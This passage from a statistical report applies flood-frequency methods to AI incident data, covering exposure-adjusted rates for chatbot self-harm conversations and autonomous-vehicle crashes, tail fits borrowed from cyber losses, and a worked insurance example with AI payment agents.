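- Based on OpenAI's tests, they assumed that chatbots replied badly in 60% of these conversations until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October. That gives about 2.4 million harmful conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025.

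Harmful conversations therefore rose to 1.7 times their previous number while exposure tripled, so the harm per conversation fell by about 45%. (The paper prints this calculation upside down, as 3/1.7, but its answer of 0.55 is right.) Mengesha and colleagues call this pattern "mitigating" because more people are exposed but each exposure is less harmful. Their simulation gave this label a weight of 59%, against 10% for a worsening rate and 32% for no clear classification.

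Most of the uncertain inputs hardly affect the estimated 45% fall in harm per conversation. The harm estimate is the exposure estimate multiplied by the share of bad replies, so an error in the number of users or in the 0.15% changes both by the same proportion. If only 0.075% of users had such conversations in 2024, exposure grew sixfold instead of threefold, but harm per conversation still fell by 45%. The simulation ignored this connection by varying harm and exposure independently.

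The decline depends almost entirely on the shares of bad replies, which are the least reliable inputs. OpenAI chose its test conversations because they were likely to produce bad replies. It warns that the error rates are "not representative of average production traffic," so the totals of 2.4 million and 4 million are probably much too high. OpenAI also counted every reply that didn't fully comply with its guidelines, not only those that failed to discourage suicide. Clinicians rating the replies agreed with each other only 71–77% of the time.

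The trend could still be right if the tests were equally unrepresentative throughout. This seems plausible for the October update, because the failure rate fell by 61% in OpenAI's automated tests and by an estimated 65% after release. The earlier improvement is more doubtful. A fall from 60% to 8% is an 87% reduction, but clinicians who compared the October model with the older GPT-4o on difficult conversations found only 52% fewer bad replies.

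The table recalculates the result under other assumptions, using approximate monthly user numbers. In 2024 the share of bad replies is always 60%.

| Assumption | Share of bad replies in 2025 | Change from 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| As published | 33% | −45% |
| Other companies' chatbots, with a third of all use, did not improve | 42% | −30% |
| The only improvement was a 52% reduction in October | 49% | −19% |
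| Both | 52% | −13% |

The harm per conversation falls in every row, so the direction is more believable than the size.

### Figures measured over all conversations

OpenAI released the 0.15% figure after a family publicly alleged that ChatGPT had guided a teenager to suicide, according to the Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress*. The figure doesn't have the timing problem of a first-fatality estimate, because OpenAI could have measured it in any week, whether or not anyone had died. It corresponds to about 1.2 million people a week, and the case that prompted the measurement could add at most one. Even if the death was OpenAI's only reason for measuring, the stopping rule would have a negligible effect on the figure.

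Other kinds of selection could remain. OpenAI published the figures when it announced an improved model, and readers can't tell whether it would have published a disappointing result. A widely reported death may also change what people type, since some users may test the chatbot with alarming messages and others may stop confiding in it. Mengesha and colleagues applied a figure from October 2025 to two whole years, so an unusual measurement period would distort both totals.

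False alarms can also inflate estimates of rare events. Suppose 0.1% of users have such conversations and OpenAI's system detects all of them, but it also wrongly flags 0.05% of everyone else. The measured figure is then 0.15%, and a third of the flagged users are false alarms. OpenAI acknowledges that small differences in measurement can change the figures significantly, and that later figures may not be comparable with earlier ones.

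### Crashes per million miles

Automated vehicles have a more natural denominator, miles driven, but the estimates still need checking. Mengesha and colleagues counted 537 US crashes causing injury or property damage in 2024 and 1,021 in 2025, most of which involved property damage. They estimated mileage at 57 million in 2024 and 187 million in 2025. The number of crashes nearly doubled, but the estimated rate fell from 9.4 to 5.4 crashes per million miles.

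The mileage for 2025 is uncertain. Mengesha and colleagues estimated that Waymo's cars had driven about 170 million miles in total by the end of that year, which matches the 170.7 million that Chowdhry (2026) reported in *Waymo*. To estimate the mileage of the whole industry, they averaged two figures for Waymo's share, 49% of miles and 68% of crash reports. Using the 68% as a share of miles assumes that Waymo's cars crash exactly as often per mile as its competitors' cars, which is part of what a crash rate is meant to test. The 2025 rate is about 4.4 crashes per million miles using 49% alone and about 7.5 using 68%.

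The definition of a reportable crash also changed during 2025. From June 16, companies no longer had to report many minor crashes in which another vehicle hit theirs and the damage was $1,000 or less, according to NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission to the Office of Management and Budget* (2026). The new rules also removed most duplicate reports of the same crash. Waymo (2025) flagged the change in the notes to its crash data.

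To explain the whole decline from 9.4 to 5.4, the new rules would have had to remove about 740 crashes from the second half of 2025, which seems unlikely when only 1,021 remained for the whole year. If the true 2025 rate was 7.5, the rules would have had to remove only about 270, which is more plausible. An analyst could avoid the problem by counting only crashes that were reportable under both sets of rules, such as those where an airbag deployed.

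NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* warns that its counts aren't adjusted for distance driven, so a company with more crashes may have driven much farther. The regulator doesn't require companies to report mileage, and in 2026 it declined to add mileage to the reports because it uses them to find defects, not to compare companies.

### The insurers' index

General-purpose AI has no standard unit of exposure comparable to miles driven. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* instead combines several imperfect measures into two indices, both starting at 1 in 2023. The incident index averages entries in the AI Incident Database, lawsuits, and OpenAI's and Anthropic's figures on rule-breaking content and banned accounts. The usage index averages numbers of users, messages, the amount of text processed, and business spending on AI models, with spending given double weight.

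By 2025 the incident index had reached 3.8 and the usage index 19.3, so the ratio of incidents to usage had fallen by about 80%. Leaving out any one series gives a fall of between 69% and 89%. The ratio fell in 44 of the 45 combinations tested with one or two series removed.

This shows that no single series is responsible for the decline, but removing series can't detect a bias that most of them share. According to the insurers' report, underreporting in the AI Incident Database may be growing, which would make the ratio fall even if AI became no safer. Better detection raises the ratio, because a company that looks harder for abuse bans more accounts. Many of the bans prevented harm, so they aren't incidents in the same sense as a death or a lawsuit.

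The rate falls much less when the numerator and denominator cover the same activity. Between 2023 and 2025, public incidents roughly doubled while business spending on AI models grew 25-fold, so incidents per dollar fell by 91%. But most of the incidents involve consumers, whose use isn't measured by business spending. The only comparison within one company uses OpenAI's moderation figures and ChatGPT messages. From 2024 to 2025, moderation grew 5.1 times and messages grew 5.8 times, so moderation per message fell by only about 12%.

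The insurers' report acknowledges that three yearly values can't establish a statistically significant trend, and it doesn't present the ratio as an absolute rate. An insurer could reasonably treat the ratio as weak evidence that use is growing faster than incidents, but not as a basis for setting a premium.

### Growth in use and changes to the system

Flood methods assume that the trigger event comes from the same process as the earlier data. Barlow and colleagues treat each year's highest flow as an independent draw from one unchanging distribution. This assumption fails for AI records when use grows and when companies replace their models, but only growth is simple to correct for.

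Suppose people use a system at rate $u(t)$ at time $t$, and each unit of use carries the same risk $\lambda$. Incidents then happen at rate $\lambda u(t)$ per month, which rises with use. If the analyst instead measures the record by cumulative exposure,

$$s(t) = \int_0^t u(v)\,dv,$$

incidents happen at the constant rate $\lambda$ per unit of $s$. All the earlier Poisson formulas then apply, including those for records that end on a failure. For example, a chatbot might have 1, 3 and 8 billion conversations in three successive years, with 1, 3 and 8 severe incidents. The yearly count rises eightfold, but the rate stays at one per billion conversations.

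Growth can still change the rate if the new use is more or less dangerous than the old. Waymo publishes its mileage by city, from 80.6 million miles in Phoenix to 5.4 million in Atlanta through March 2026. Its overall crash rate could fall just because it expanded fastest where the roads were quietest, so it makes sense to compare each city's crash rate with that city's earlier rate.

Dividing by exposure doesn't help when the system changes. Suppose an old model had ten severe incidents in 100 million conversations before its developer withdrew it. Its replacement has its first severe incident after another 100 million conversations, which prompts an analysis. Pooling the records gives 5.5 incidents per 100 million conversations, which is probably wrong for both models. Separate analyses give the old model a time-ended interval of 4.8 to 18.4 per 100 million and the new model a failure-ended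 interval of 0.03 to 3.7. The new model is probably safer, but one incident is too few to estimate by how much.

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* argues that AI changes too fast for conventional actuarial models, noting that the length of tasks AI agents can complete alone doubles roughly every four months. It also suggests that the worst incidents are becoming more severe even as systems become more reliable.

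### When to drop old incidents

An analyst should consider dropping old incidents when a change to the system, its safeguards or its users has plausibly altered how the harm happens. The analyst should base the cut-off on something other than the incidents, such as a release date. New training on conversations about suicide could justify a fresh start for self-harm incidents, but a redesigned payment page could not. The analyst has to drop the old exposure along with the old incidents, and apply the same rule whether the record after the change is good or bad.

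Even after a real change, a slightly outdated record may be more useful than a very short one. Let $k$ be the old exposure divided by the new, $\rho$ the old rate divided by the new, and $m$ the number of incidents expected in the new exposure. If incidents follow a Poisson process in both periods, pooling the records gives a smaller mean squared error for the new rate when

$$m < \frac{k + 2 - \rho}{k(\rho - 1)^2}$$

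Suppose there is four times as much old exposure as new, and the old rate was double the new one. Dropping the old record is then better if the analyst expects more than one new incident. That threshold rises to 4.5 expected incidents if the old rate was 50% higher than the new one, and to 19 if it was 25% higher. Nobody knows $\rho$ exactly, but tests of both models on the same tasks could suggest a plausible range. The formula treats the exposures as fixed in advance, so the analyst should first correct for the trigger event. It is derived from the Poisson model, and nobody seems to have tested it on AI incidents.

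A compromise is to give the old data less weight. For instance, counting old incidents and old exposure at a quarter of their actual values keeps some of the information while reducing the bias from an outdated rate. The weight is a judgement, so the analyst should report the result for several weights.

Shorter records give much less precise estimates. In a failure-ended record, the upper limit of the 95% interval is 2.4 times the lower limit with 20 incidents, 6.3 times with five, 23 times with two and 146 times with one. The timing bias also grows, so an analyst who drops old incidents to allow for changing systems has to correct for that bias more carefully.

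### Trends that end on an event

Instead of dropping old data, an analyst can fit a trend. In the trend that Barlow and colleagues fitted to the river Lune, the location of the yearly maxima changes by a fixed amount each year:

$$\mu_t = \alpha_0 + \beta t$$

With only a few years of data, the estimated trend was unrealistically large and extremely uncertain, but it generally shrank as the record grew. By 2015 the trend made little difference to the estimated 200-year flood, and the stopping rule seemed to have almost no effect on the trend.

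This is reassuring for a record of 48 years, but not for one of five. In an ordinary straight-line fit to $n$ equally spaced values, raising the last value by an amount $\Delta$ increases the slope by

$$\frac{6\Delta}{n(n+1)}$$

The same increase therefore affects the slope about 78 times as much in a five-year record as in a 48-year one. Barlow and colleagues fitted a different distribution, so this ratio is only a rough guide, but it helps explain why the bigger flood of 2015 changed the trend less than the flood of 1995. Their simulations didn't include trends, so they don't show how well the conditional estimates would work when there is a trend.

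A trend in the rate of incidents has a similar problem, but sometimes an exact correction. Reliability engineers often assume that the expected number of failures grows as a power $b$ of exposure. If $b$ is 1, the rate is constant, and if it is higher, failures are becoming more frequent. For a record that ends on its $n$-th failure, with failures at exposures $t_1, \dots, t_n$, the standard estimate and its average are

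$$\hat b = \frac{n}{\sum_{i=1}^{n-1}\log(t_n/t_i)}, \qquad E[\hat b] = \frac{n}{n-2}\,b \qquad (n \geq 3)$$

With five failures and a constant rate, the estimate averages 1.67, which would mean that the rate rises by 59% each time exposure doubles. A company that looks for a trend just after its fifth severe incident could therefore easily conclude that its system is getting worse when it isn't. With 20 failures, the estimate is only 11% too high on average. Multiplying the estimate by $(n-2)/n$ removes the bias, but this correction assumes that the rate changes smoothly with exposure, so it wouldn't suit a sudden change of model.

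### Forecasting incident counts

Most forecasts of AI incidents extrapolate from recorded counts. A typical method fits a Poisson regression to the AI Incident Database's yearly totals, allowing for faster growth after 2021 and giving recent years more weight. One such forecast is that 6 to 11 times as many incidents will be recorded in 2030 as in recent years. In tests on past data, its method didn't beat a simple average every year, but it was much more accurate in 2024, when recorded incidents surged.

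The forecast contains no measure of exposure. It uses calendar time as a proxy for growing use, changes in systems and changes in how incidents are recorded, so it assumes that their combined effect will continue. Giving recent years extra weight also makes the forecast more sensitive to a burst of reporting after a publicised failure.

The forecast 6- to 11-fold growth in recorded incidents over five years is about 43% to 62% a year. The insurers' usage index more than quadrupled each year between 2023 and 2025, so incidents could grow at that pace while the harm per use keeps falling. If growth in use slowed sharply, the same forecast could mean that harm per use was rising.

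A more useful forecast would separately predict use, the rate of incidents per unit of use and the probability that an incident is recorded, then multiply them. If use grows fivefold, the rate halves and the recording probability doubles, the count of recorded incidents grows fivefold. A regulator needs the forecast count to estimate how many reports its staff must process, and the forecast rate to decide whether to restrict a product.

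## Judging whether flood methods fit AI severity data

A river gauge records every flood in cubic metres per second, so we know the Lune's 2015 flood was 24% bigger than its 1995 flood. AI incident records rarely allow such a comparison. Without a numerical severity scale, an analyst can't fit a tail, because a return level is a number on that scale.

### What the severity scales measure

Deaths are the clearest measure of severity, but nearly every individual chatbot case that Mengesha and colleagues found had one victim. Death counts that are nearly all one give almost no information about rare, larger events.

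Money is a better measure, but few AI incidents have a monetary figure attached. Insurance claims do, but Henderson, Solomko and colleagues (2026) point out in *Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens* that a claim leaves out the part of a loss below the deductible or above the policy's limit. Leaving out the part above the limit makes the tail look thinner than it is.

The fullest set of severity ratings is in MIT's *AI Incident Tracker*. A language model reads the reports behind each entry in the AI Incident Database and rates 13 types of harm on five levels, from negligible (1) to catastrophic (5). "Negligible" includes incidents with no reported harm of that type, so the lowest level mixes harmless incidents with poorly reported ones. MIT also counts how many incidents harmed or put at risk more than 1,000 people, and how many more than 1 million. Suppose 100 incidents passed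 the first threshold and five passed the second. A power law through those two points would have a shape of 2.3, but some power law would fit any two such points, so two counts aren't enough to test whether a power law is the right curve.

The five levels are ordinal, so a 4 is worse than a 3 by some unknown amount. In *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (2025), Mylius, who developed the tool, does not treat the levels as equivalent across types of harm, so a 4 for financial loss needn't match a 4 for physical injury. The scale also stops at 5, however bad the catastrophe.

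The harm categories come mostly from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. CSET's *Adding structure to AI Harm* left the severity and spread of harm for future versions of its framework, and the tracker added its own criteria for the levels. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024) counted only 214 incidents with CSET classifications to build on.

The scores have had little validation. Mylius's spot checks suggested that about 20% of incidents had a severity rating one or two points away from a human's. Errors like these tend to inflate the top level, because many more incidents belong below it than in it. Suppose 100 incidents belong at level 4 and 10 at level 5, and the tool misrates a fifth of each group, rating half of the misrated level 4 incidents too high. Level 5 then loses two incidents and gains ten, so it appears to contain 18.

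Booth's *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms* (2026) reported in January that the approach had not yet been fully validated. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) then described a pilot study in which two reviewers independently rated ten incidents for ten types of harm. Their agreement on severity was only 0.31, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. Several language models matched or exceeded that figure, but it is a low standard. The comparison also favours the models, because their ratings were compared with the reviewers' agreed answers, which are probably less erratic than one person's first attempt.

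MIT plans to reclassify the whole database with a different model and revised instructions. An analyst comparing severity over time should therefore use scores from only one version. The report also warns that language models can bunch their ratings in a narrow band, which would hide the extremes.

Anyone who converts severity levels to numbers is choosing how heavy the tail is instead of estimating it from the data. Abraham and colleagues assigned weights of 1, 3, 10 and 50 to four impact levels, which gave their 75 autonomous-vehicle incidents a total weight of 180. No incident was at the top level, not even the 2016 Tesla and 2018 Uber deaths, apparently because the field they used reflects regulatory or societal impact more than injury. Moving those two deaths to the top level would raise the total by more than half.

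Worst-case coding creates a similar problem. Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025) classified 499 incidents by hand in *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*. They assumed the worst where the reports didn't establish whether harm had occurred. For example, when a chatbot persuaded someone to have a dog put down, they treated the decision as a mistake. This is reasonable for listing kinds of harm, but an analyst who estimated severity from data coded this way would get a tail that partly reflects losses that may not have occurred.

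An analyst can still use ordinal scores to calculate the rate at which incidents reach level 4. In *AI Harmonics*, Vei, Giudici and colleagues (2025) propose a harm measure that uses ordinal severity and needs no precise numerical estimates. Neither approach can estimate the size of a 200-year loss.

### Composite entries

Even a numerical scale can mislead if the entries aren't single events. In Mengesha and colleagues' self-harm search, the 12 matching entries from 2025 represented between 10,014 and 110,025 harms, nearly all of them from two composite stories. Of the other ten entries, six described one person each, three described safety tests and one was a third composite. The average entry therefore represents between about 830 and 9,200 harms, although half the entries describe only one person.

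A distribution fitted to these numbers would have an extremely heavy tail, mainly because companies and journalists bundle harms together. One composite comes from OpenAI's statement about suicidal users, which covered its whole user base. Treating it as one incident is like putting a year's total rainfall in a list of daily readings. The harm counts are also a language model's estimates, with an elevenfold range, so the fit would depend most on a value that was estimated rather than observed, the largest one. An analyst should keep composites out of the severity data and use them, if at all, to estimate exposure or the overall rate.

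### Tail fits for AI and cyber losses

Nobody seems to have published a tail fit to AI incident losses, and the nearest substitute is a fit to news coverage. Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *RiskNet*, grouped 264,776 news reports into 54,386 AI incidents and found that the number of reports per incident roughly followed a *power law*, in which the share of values above $x$ falls in proportion to $x^{-a}$. The shape parameter used for floods is then $1/a$. Their fit implies a shape of about 0.65 for publicity, but the shape for severity may differ, since a harmless viral video could easily attract more reports than a fatal crash. The method may also have cut off the far tail, because the largest incident had 151 reports and each of the two searches retrieved 150 candidates per article.

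People who need an AI loss distribution therefore borrow one. Perrier (2025), in *Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk*, suggests starting with failures of comparable non-AI machinery and adding a small probability of a draw from a heavy-tailed distribution. Experts would choose that probability and the distribution's shape until real data were available, so the tail would at first be entirely an assumption. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026), a proposal for insuring AI agents, uses software and cyber losses only to check that its range of severities is plausible, and does not estimate claim rates from them.

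Data breaches have a natural scale, the number of personal records exposed. Edwards, Hofmeyr and Forrest (2016), in *Hype and heavy tails*, asked whether a run of widely publicised breaches meant that the problem was getting worse. In a decade of public data, neither the size nor the frequency of breaches had increased, and the headlines had changed people's impression of the trend much more than the estimate. Government Technology's *Research Sheds New Light on Big Data Breaches* reported that the number of large breaches had fallen slightly. Edwards and colleagues fitted a lognormal distribution, whose tail is heavy enough to produce an occasional enormous breach without any change in the underlying risk.

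*The Extreme Risk of Personal Data Breaches & The Erosion of Privacy* (2015), by contrast, found that large breaches were getting larger. For breaches of more than 50,000 records, it estimated a power law with $a = 0.47$, cut off at a maximum of 152 million records. The cut-off gives an average breach size of 3.1 million records, which would otherwise be infinite.

In *Data breaches in the catastrophe framework & beyond*, Wheatley, Hofmann and Sornette (2019) separated hacks from other breaches and found that hacks were becoming larger and more frequent. In mid-2018 they predicted that hackers would expose about 0.5 billion US records in the rest of the year, with a 5% chance of more than 7 billion. The total was close to 0.5 billion, which is encouraging but barely tests their estimate of how likely extreme totals are. Their results may differ from those of Edwards and colleagues partly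 because the two studies covered different classes of breaches.

Henderson and colleagues' fit is the most relevant to AI because it covers single events with several victims. They used a language model to sort cyber insurance claims from 2020 to 2024, and found more than 150 such events behind over 5,000 claims. They measured size by the number of victims, weighted to allow for differences in the number of claims each year. A power law with $a = 0.74$ fitted acceptably, so an event ten times larger is about 5.5 times rarer. (One equation prints the exponent as −1.74, but the answer of 5.5 uses the correct −0.74.)

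The largest event was MOVEit, a 2023 breach of file-transfer software. On average, the fits gave an event 100 times larger a return period of 206 years, with a standard deviation of 621 years. These figures come from 10,000 random resamples of the data, about 37% of which would leave out MOVEit. Some of the spread therefore reflects how the tail changes without MOVEit, although no separate fit is reported for that case.

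The 206-year figure is also an average of return periods, and a few thin-tailed fits can raise that average enormously. Averaging the yearly probabilities, which matter more for an insurer's expected losses, would give a shorter return period.

A comparison with history raises further doubts. In the fits, events ten times the size of MOVEit occur about once every 28 years, but a separate list of cyber catastrophes contains nine in 28 years. If the rate had been constant at one in 28 years, the chance of nine or more would be about one in a million. Henderson and colleagues reply that 82% of the losses on that list came between 1998 and 2004, and that the number of victims is only a rough guide to cost. CrowdStrike's faulty update in 2024 cost more than MOVEit but ranked third by victims.

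The table converts these results to the shape parameter used for floods.

| Source | Data | Measure of size | Shape |
|---|---|---|---|
| River Lune, with the 2015 flood | 48 yearly maxima | Flow | 0.04 |
| Zhang and colleagues | 54,386 AI incidents | News reports | About 0.65 |
| Henderson and colleagues | Over 150 cyber events | Weighted victims | About 1.35 |
| *The Extreme Risk of Personal Data Breaches & The Erosion of Privacy* | Breaches of over 50,000 records | Records | About 2.1, up to a maximum |
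| Edwards and colleagues | A decade of breaches | Records | Lognormal, so zero in the limit |

A lognormal tail eventually becomes thinner than any power law, but the two can look alike over the range of the data. Henderson and colleagues found that a lognormal fitted slightly better than their power law, though not significantly. They kept the power law because they wanted a worst case.

The cyber shapes are far outside the range of the flood simulations, which used 0.2 and −0.2. The exact result for exponential losses can help here, though nobody seems to have applied it this way. If losses above some level follow a power law, their logarithms follow an exponential distribution whose average is the shape. So if data collection stops at the first loss above a fixed threshold that one loss in 100 exceeds, the standard estimate of the shape is 17% too high on average. That error raises the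 estimated one-in-1,000 loss by 26% if the true shape is 0.2, and to nearly five times the true value if the shape is 1.35. Excluding the trigger event makes the estimated shape 5% too low, which lowers the estimated one-in-1,000 loss by about a third when the true shape is 1.35. If AI losses resemble cyber losses, the choice of correction matters much more than it does for floods.

### Checking the flood assumptions

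Flood methods assume independent events, and some AI incident counts are close to meeting that assumption. In Abraham and colleagues' data, the monthly variance of autonomous-vehicle incidents was 1.2 times the mean, compared with exactly 1 for a Poisson process. Their deepfake model implies a variance about five times the mean at the average of about three incidents a month. Dependence makes the interval around a tail estimate too narrow, because ten losses from one fault contain less information than ten from separate faults. For a count with five times the Poisson variance, the interval should be roughly twice as wide as one that assumes independence. Dependence doesn't consistently push the estimate itself up or down.

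The assumption of one stable process fails more clearly, partly because companies replace their models. Abraham and colleagues also found a break in the deepfake series in March 2022, after which recorded incidents stayed above their earlier level for 43 months, even allowing for public attention and the availability of software. Old data make the estimated tail too thin if severity is rising and too heavy if safeguards are improving. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* describes a change from invented refund policies in 2022 to wrongful-death suits in 2025, which makes an underestimate more likely. But mixing types of loss can make the tail look too heavy. If most losses come from a process that averages $1 million and a few from one that averages $20 million, a single curve fitted to both will show a heavy tail even if neither process has one.

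Databases could plausibly record every incident above a threshold when the harm is deaths that authorities investigate, but not for most other AI harms. Bigger incidents are more likely to make the news, so the recorded tail will usually be too heavy. If the chance of an incident being recorded doubled with every tenfold increase in the incident's size, a true shape parameter of 1.35 would appear as about 2.3. Raising the modelling threshold until nearly every incident above it is on record would remove this bias, but might leave too few incidents to fit.

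Very few AI analyses have a known stopping threshold. With full conditioning, guessing a threshold that is too low can make the estimate too high, while guessing one just below the trigger event can make it too low. The threshold may also be on something other than severity, such as press coverage. If heavy coverage sets off the analysis and is only loosely related to harm, the trigger event may be fairly ordinary in size. The standard estimate would then need little correction, and partial conditioning on a severity threshold would make it too low.

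The last assumption is that there is a long record before the trigger event. The Lune had 47 years of records, whereas chatbots have been in wide use for about four years. A once-in-decades trigger will therefore probably make the standard estimate much too high and the exclusion estimate too low. Many losses help fit the curve, but they don't make up for the missing years. A cyber record that began in 2005 would have missed the period that produced 82% of the catastrophe losses on the historical list.

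### When one fault causes many incidents

Three companies provide the models behind more than 80% of AI deployments, according to *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, so one defect could cause losses at thousands of businesses on the same day. The analyst must then decide whether to count one incident or thousands. Wheatley and colleagues describe the same choice for a breach at a shared supplier, which can count as a single event or as a set of dependent events at its customers, and they consider the second description richer.

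Suppose an insurer receives 100 unrelated AI claims in a year, each for $1 million, and a faulty model update then causes another 200 claims of the same size. Counting each claim separately gives 300 incidents of equal size, with no sign of a heavy tail. Grouping the claims by cause gives 101 incidents, the largest of which cost $200 million. The total is $300 million either way, so the grouping hardly affects the average yearly cost, but it greatly affects the estimated chance of a disastrous year. An insurer that treats the 300 claims as independent will badly underestimate that chance.

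Grouping also affects what the insurer should leave out of the count. If the faulty update prompted the analysis, the trigger event is all 200 claims, so the insurer should drop all of them, which leaves 100 claims rather than 299. The event should stay in the severity data as one loss of $200 million, with a correction for the stopping rule.

Real records rarely show clearly which reports describe the same incident. Zhang and colleagues first merged reports so that if A matched B and B matched C, all three became one incident. This produced one "incident" with more than 260,000 reports, nearly the whole dataset. They then required every report in a group to match every other, which gave 54,386 incidents. On a test set with known answers, the stricter rule produced 476 groups for 351 real incidents, so it splits some incidents and probably makes the largest ones look smaller than they are.

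Henderson and colleagues' language model made few such errors. Of 300 sampled claims that it had assigned to shared events, four were assigned wrongly. In one case, the model merged a 2023 attack by the BlackCat ransomware group with the group's 2024 attack on Change Healthcare, a US payments company. An analyst of AI incidents could make the same mistake by treating every failure of one company's model as a single event, even when the causes differ.

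Hydrologists can often separate floods by the time between them, but AI incidents with a common cause can be months apart. Anthropic's four break-ins shared a misconfiguration, yet the first happened in January 2026 and the others in April or later. Under a rule based on gaps of a few days, they would count as at least two events. Grouping incidents by the faulty component makes more sense, but it requires investigating each incident, and news reports seldom include enough technical detail.

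The right unit also depends on who bears the loss. A business insuring its own chatbot needs to know how often that chatbot will fail, whether or not others fail with it. A reinsurer, which covers other insurers' losses, needs to know the size of the whole event. It also can't rely on adding customers to spread its risk, because if they all use the same model, each new customer increases the largest possible loss.

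## A worked estimate and how to report it

Most real AI records break at least one of the assumptions behind the flood methods, so the calculation is easier to follow on an invented case that satisfies them. In this example, a company's AI agents pay invoices for other businesses. In their first year the agents work for 40 million hours, 10 million in each quarter, and four incidents cost more than $1 million each. In order, the losses are $1.2 million, $1.5 million, $2 million and $40 million. The incidents have separate causes, and the company recorded all of them. Its policy is to analyse the record after any loss above $10 million, so the $40 million loss prompts an analysis and ends the record.

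The obvious calculation is 4/40, or 0.10 incidents per million agent-hours.

### Two rates instead of one

That figure combines three incidents that might not have occurred with one that was certain to be in the count. The company would have kept counting however many losses between $1 million and $10 million occurred, so the three smaller incidents are an ordinary Poisson count. Their rate is 3/40, or 0.075 per million agent-hours, and the time-ended formula gives a 95% interval of 0.015 to 0.22.

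The record was certain to end with a loss above $10 million. Dividing one loss by 40 million agent-hours gives a rate of 0.025 per million agent-hours, but an estimate based on a first failure has no finite average, so the failure-ended interval is more useful. It runs from 0.0006 to 0.092 such losses per million agent-hours, or from one every 1.6 billion hours to one every 11 million.

### Severity from four losses

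For severity, assume that losses above $1 million follow a power law, so that their logarithms follow an exponential distribution. With losses in millions of dollars, the natural logarithms $y_1$ to $y_4$ are 0.182, 0.405, 0.693 and 3.689, and the logarithm of the $10 million threshold, $c$, is 2.303. The only unknown is the mean of the logarithms, $m$. Full conditioning, which allows for the three smaller losses having stayed below the threshold and the last having passed it, gives the likelihood

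$$L(m) = \prod_{i=1}^{3}\frac{e^{-y_i/m}}{m\,(1-e^{-c/m})}\times\frac{e^{-(y_4-c)/m}}{m}$$

The best-fitting $m$ satisfies

$$4m = 2.667 + \frac{6.908}{10^{1/m}-1}$$

where 2.667 is the sum of the four logarithms minus $c$, and 6.908 is three times $c$. The solution is 0.75. Partial conditioning drops the last term, which leaves 2.667/4, or 0.67. The standard estimate is the plain average of the four logarithms, and the exclusion estimate is the average of the first three.

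The chance that an incident costs more than $100 million is $100^{-1/m}$. The last column of the table gives the corresponding return period, assuming the service keeps running for 40 million hours a year, with four incidents a year for the standard estimate and three for the others.

| Method | Estimated $m$ | Chance that an incident exceeds $100 million | Return period of such a loss |
|---|---|---|---|
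| Standard | 1.24 | 2.5% | 10 years |
| Full conditioning | 0.75 | 0.2% | 150 years |
| Partial conditioning | 0.67 | 0.1% | 330 years |
| Exclusion | 0.43 | 0.002% | 16,000 years |

The standard estimate would alarm an insurer even more than the table suggests, because a power law with $m$ above 1 has an infinite average loss. The exclusion estimate makes large losses look too rare. It implies that the chance of any loss above $10 million during the year was only about 1.4%, compared with about 14% under full conditioning. At 14%, the $40 million loss was unlucky but not very surprising.

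None of these figures is very reliable. Under full conditioning, the 95% profile-likelihood interval for $m$ runs from 0.29 to 6.0, so the chance that an incident exceeds $100 million could be anything from one in 6.5 million to 46%. Even that interval relies on an approximation meant for larger samples and assumes a power law. We can't tell whether losses follow a power law from three losses between $1.2 million and $2 million and one of $40 million. The company would do better to publish the two rates and say that it can't yet estimate the frequency of $100 million losses.

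### Which assumption matters most

Suppose the company had no written policy and the analyst had guessed the $10 million threshold. Any threshold from $2 million up to just under $40 million would fit the record equally well. The chance that an incident exceeds $100 million would then be:

| Assumed threshold | Full conditioning | Partial conditioning |
|---|---|---|
| $5 million | 3.7% | 0.4% |
| $10 million | 0.2% | 0.1% |
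| $30 million | 0.0008% | 0.0008% |

Under full conditioning, a $5 million threshold gives an answer about 4,600 times the one from a $30 million threshold, and higher than the standard estimate. Moving the threshold between these values doesn't change the estimated rates above and below it, because no loss fell between $2 million and $40 million, but it does change the sizes of loss those rates describe.

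In another version of the example, the threshold is still $10 million, but the company learned of its smaller incidents from customers' complaints. A publicised failure elsewhere made customers check their accounts, and the chance of a smaller incident being recorded rose from 50% to 100% in the last quarter. The $40 million loss would have been discovered anyway. The first 30 million hours provide only as much information about smaller incidents as 15 million fully monitored hours, so the effective exposure is 25 million hours. The estimated rate rises from 0.075 to 0.12, with an interval of 0.025 to 0.35.

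The correction can also reverse an apparent trend. If the $2 million loss was the only smaller loss in the last quarter, the recorded rate rose from 2/30 to 1/10, an increase of 50%. After correcting for the change in recording, the rate fell from 2/15 to 1/10, a decrease of 25%. With only three incidents, neither change is strong evidence of a trend.

Incomplete recording also distorts the severity estimate, because the missing losses are small. Counting each of the two earlier losses twice, to stand in for similar unreported losses, lowers $m$ under full conditioning to 0.58. The chance that an incident's loss exceeds $100 million then drops from 0.2% to 0.035%.

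The recording probability matters most for the rate of smaller incidents, and the threshold matters far more for severity. A vague stopping rule would be good enough for estimating how often the agents lose over $1 million, but not for pricing insurance against the worst losses.

The analyst will rarely know that recording exactly doubled. Mengesha and colleagues express this doubt as an uncertainty factor, $u$. The plausible range runs from the best guess divided by $u$ to the best guess multiplied by it. With a best guess of 2 and a factor of 1.5, an incident in the last quarter was between 1.3 and 3 times as likely to be recorded as an earlier one. If recording was complete by then, the rate of smaller incidents is between 0.09 and 0.15. This range is much narrower than the statistical interval, so learning more about the complaints would help less than waiting for more data.

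### What the report should state

For the original version of the case, the company could publish something like this:

> We did this analysis after a $40 million loss because our written policy requires one after any loss above $10 million. We counted every incident in which our payment agents caused a loss above $1 million, from the launch of the service until the $40 million loss. Our server logs show that the agents worked 40 million hours over that period. Three losses were below $10 million, a rate of 0.075 per million agent-hours (95% interval 0.015 to 0.22). We estimate the rate of losses above $10 million at between 0.0006 and 0.092 per million agent-hours. The overall rate is 0.10 if we include the $40 million loss and 0.075 if we leave it out. We believe we recorded every incident. If we missed half of the smaller ones before the last quarter, their rate would be 0.12. Four losses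 are too few to estimate how often a loss would exceed $100 million.

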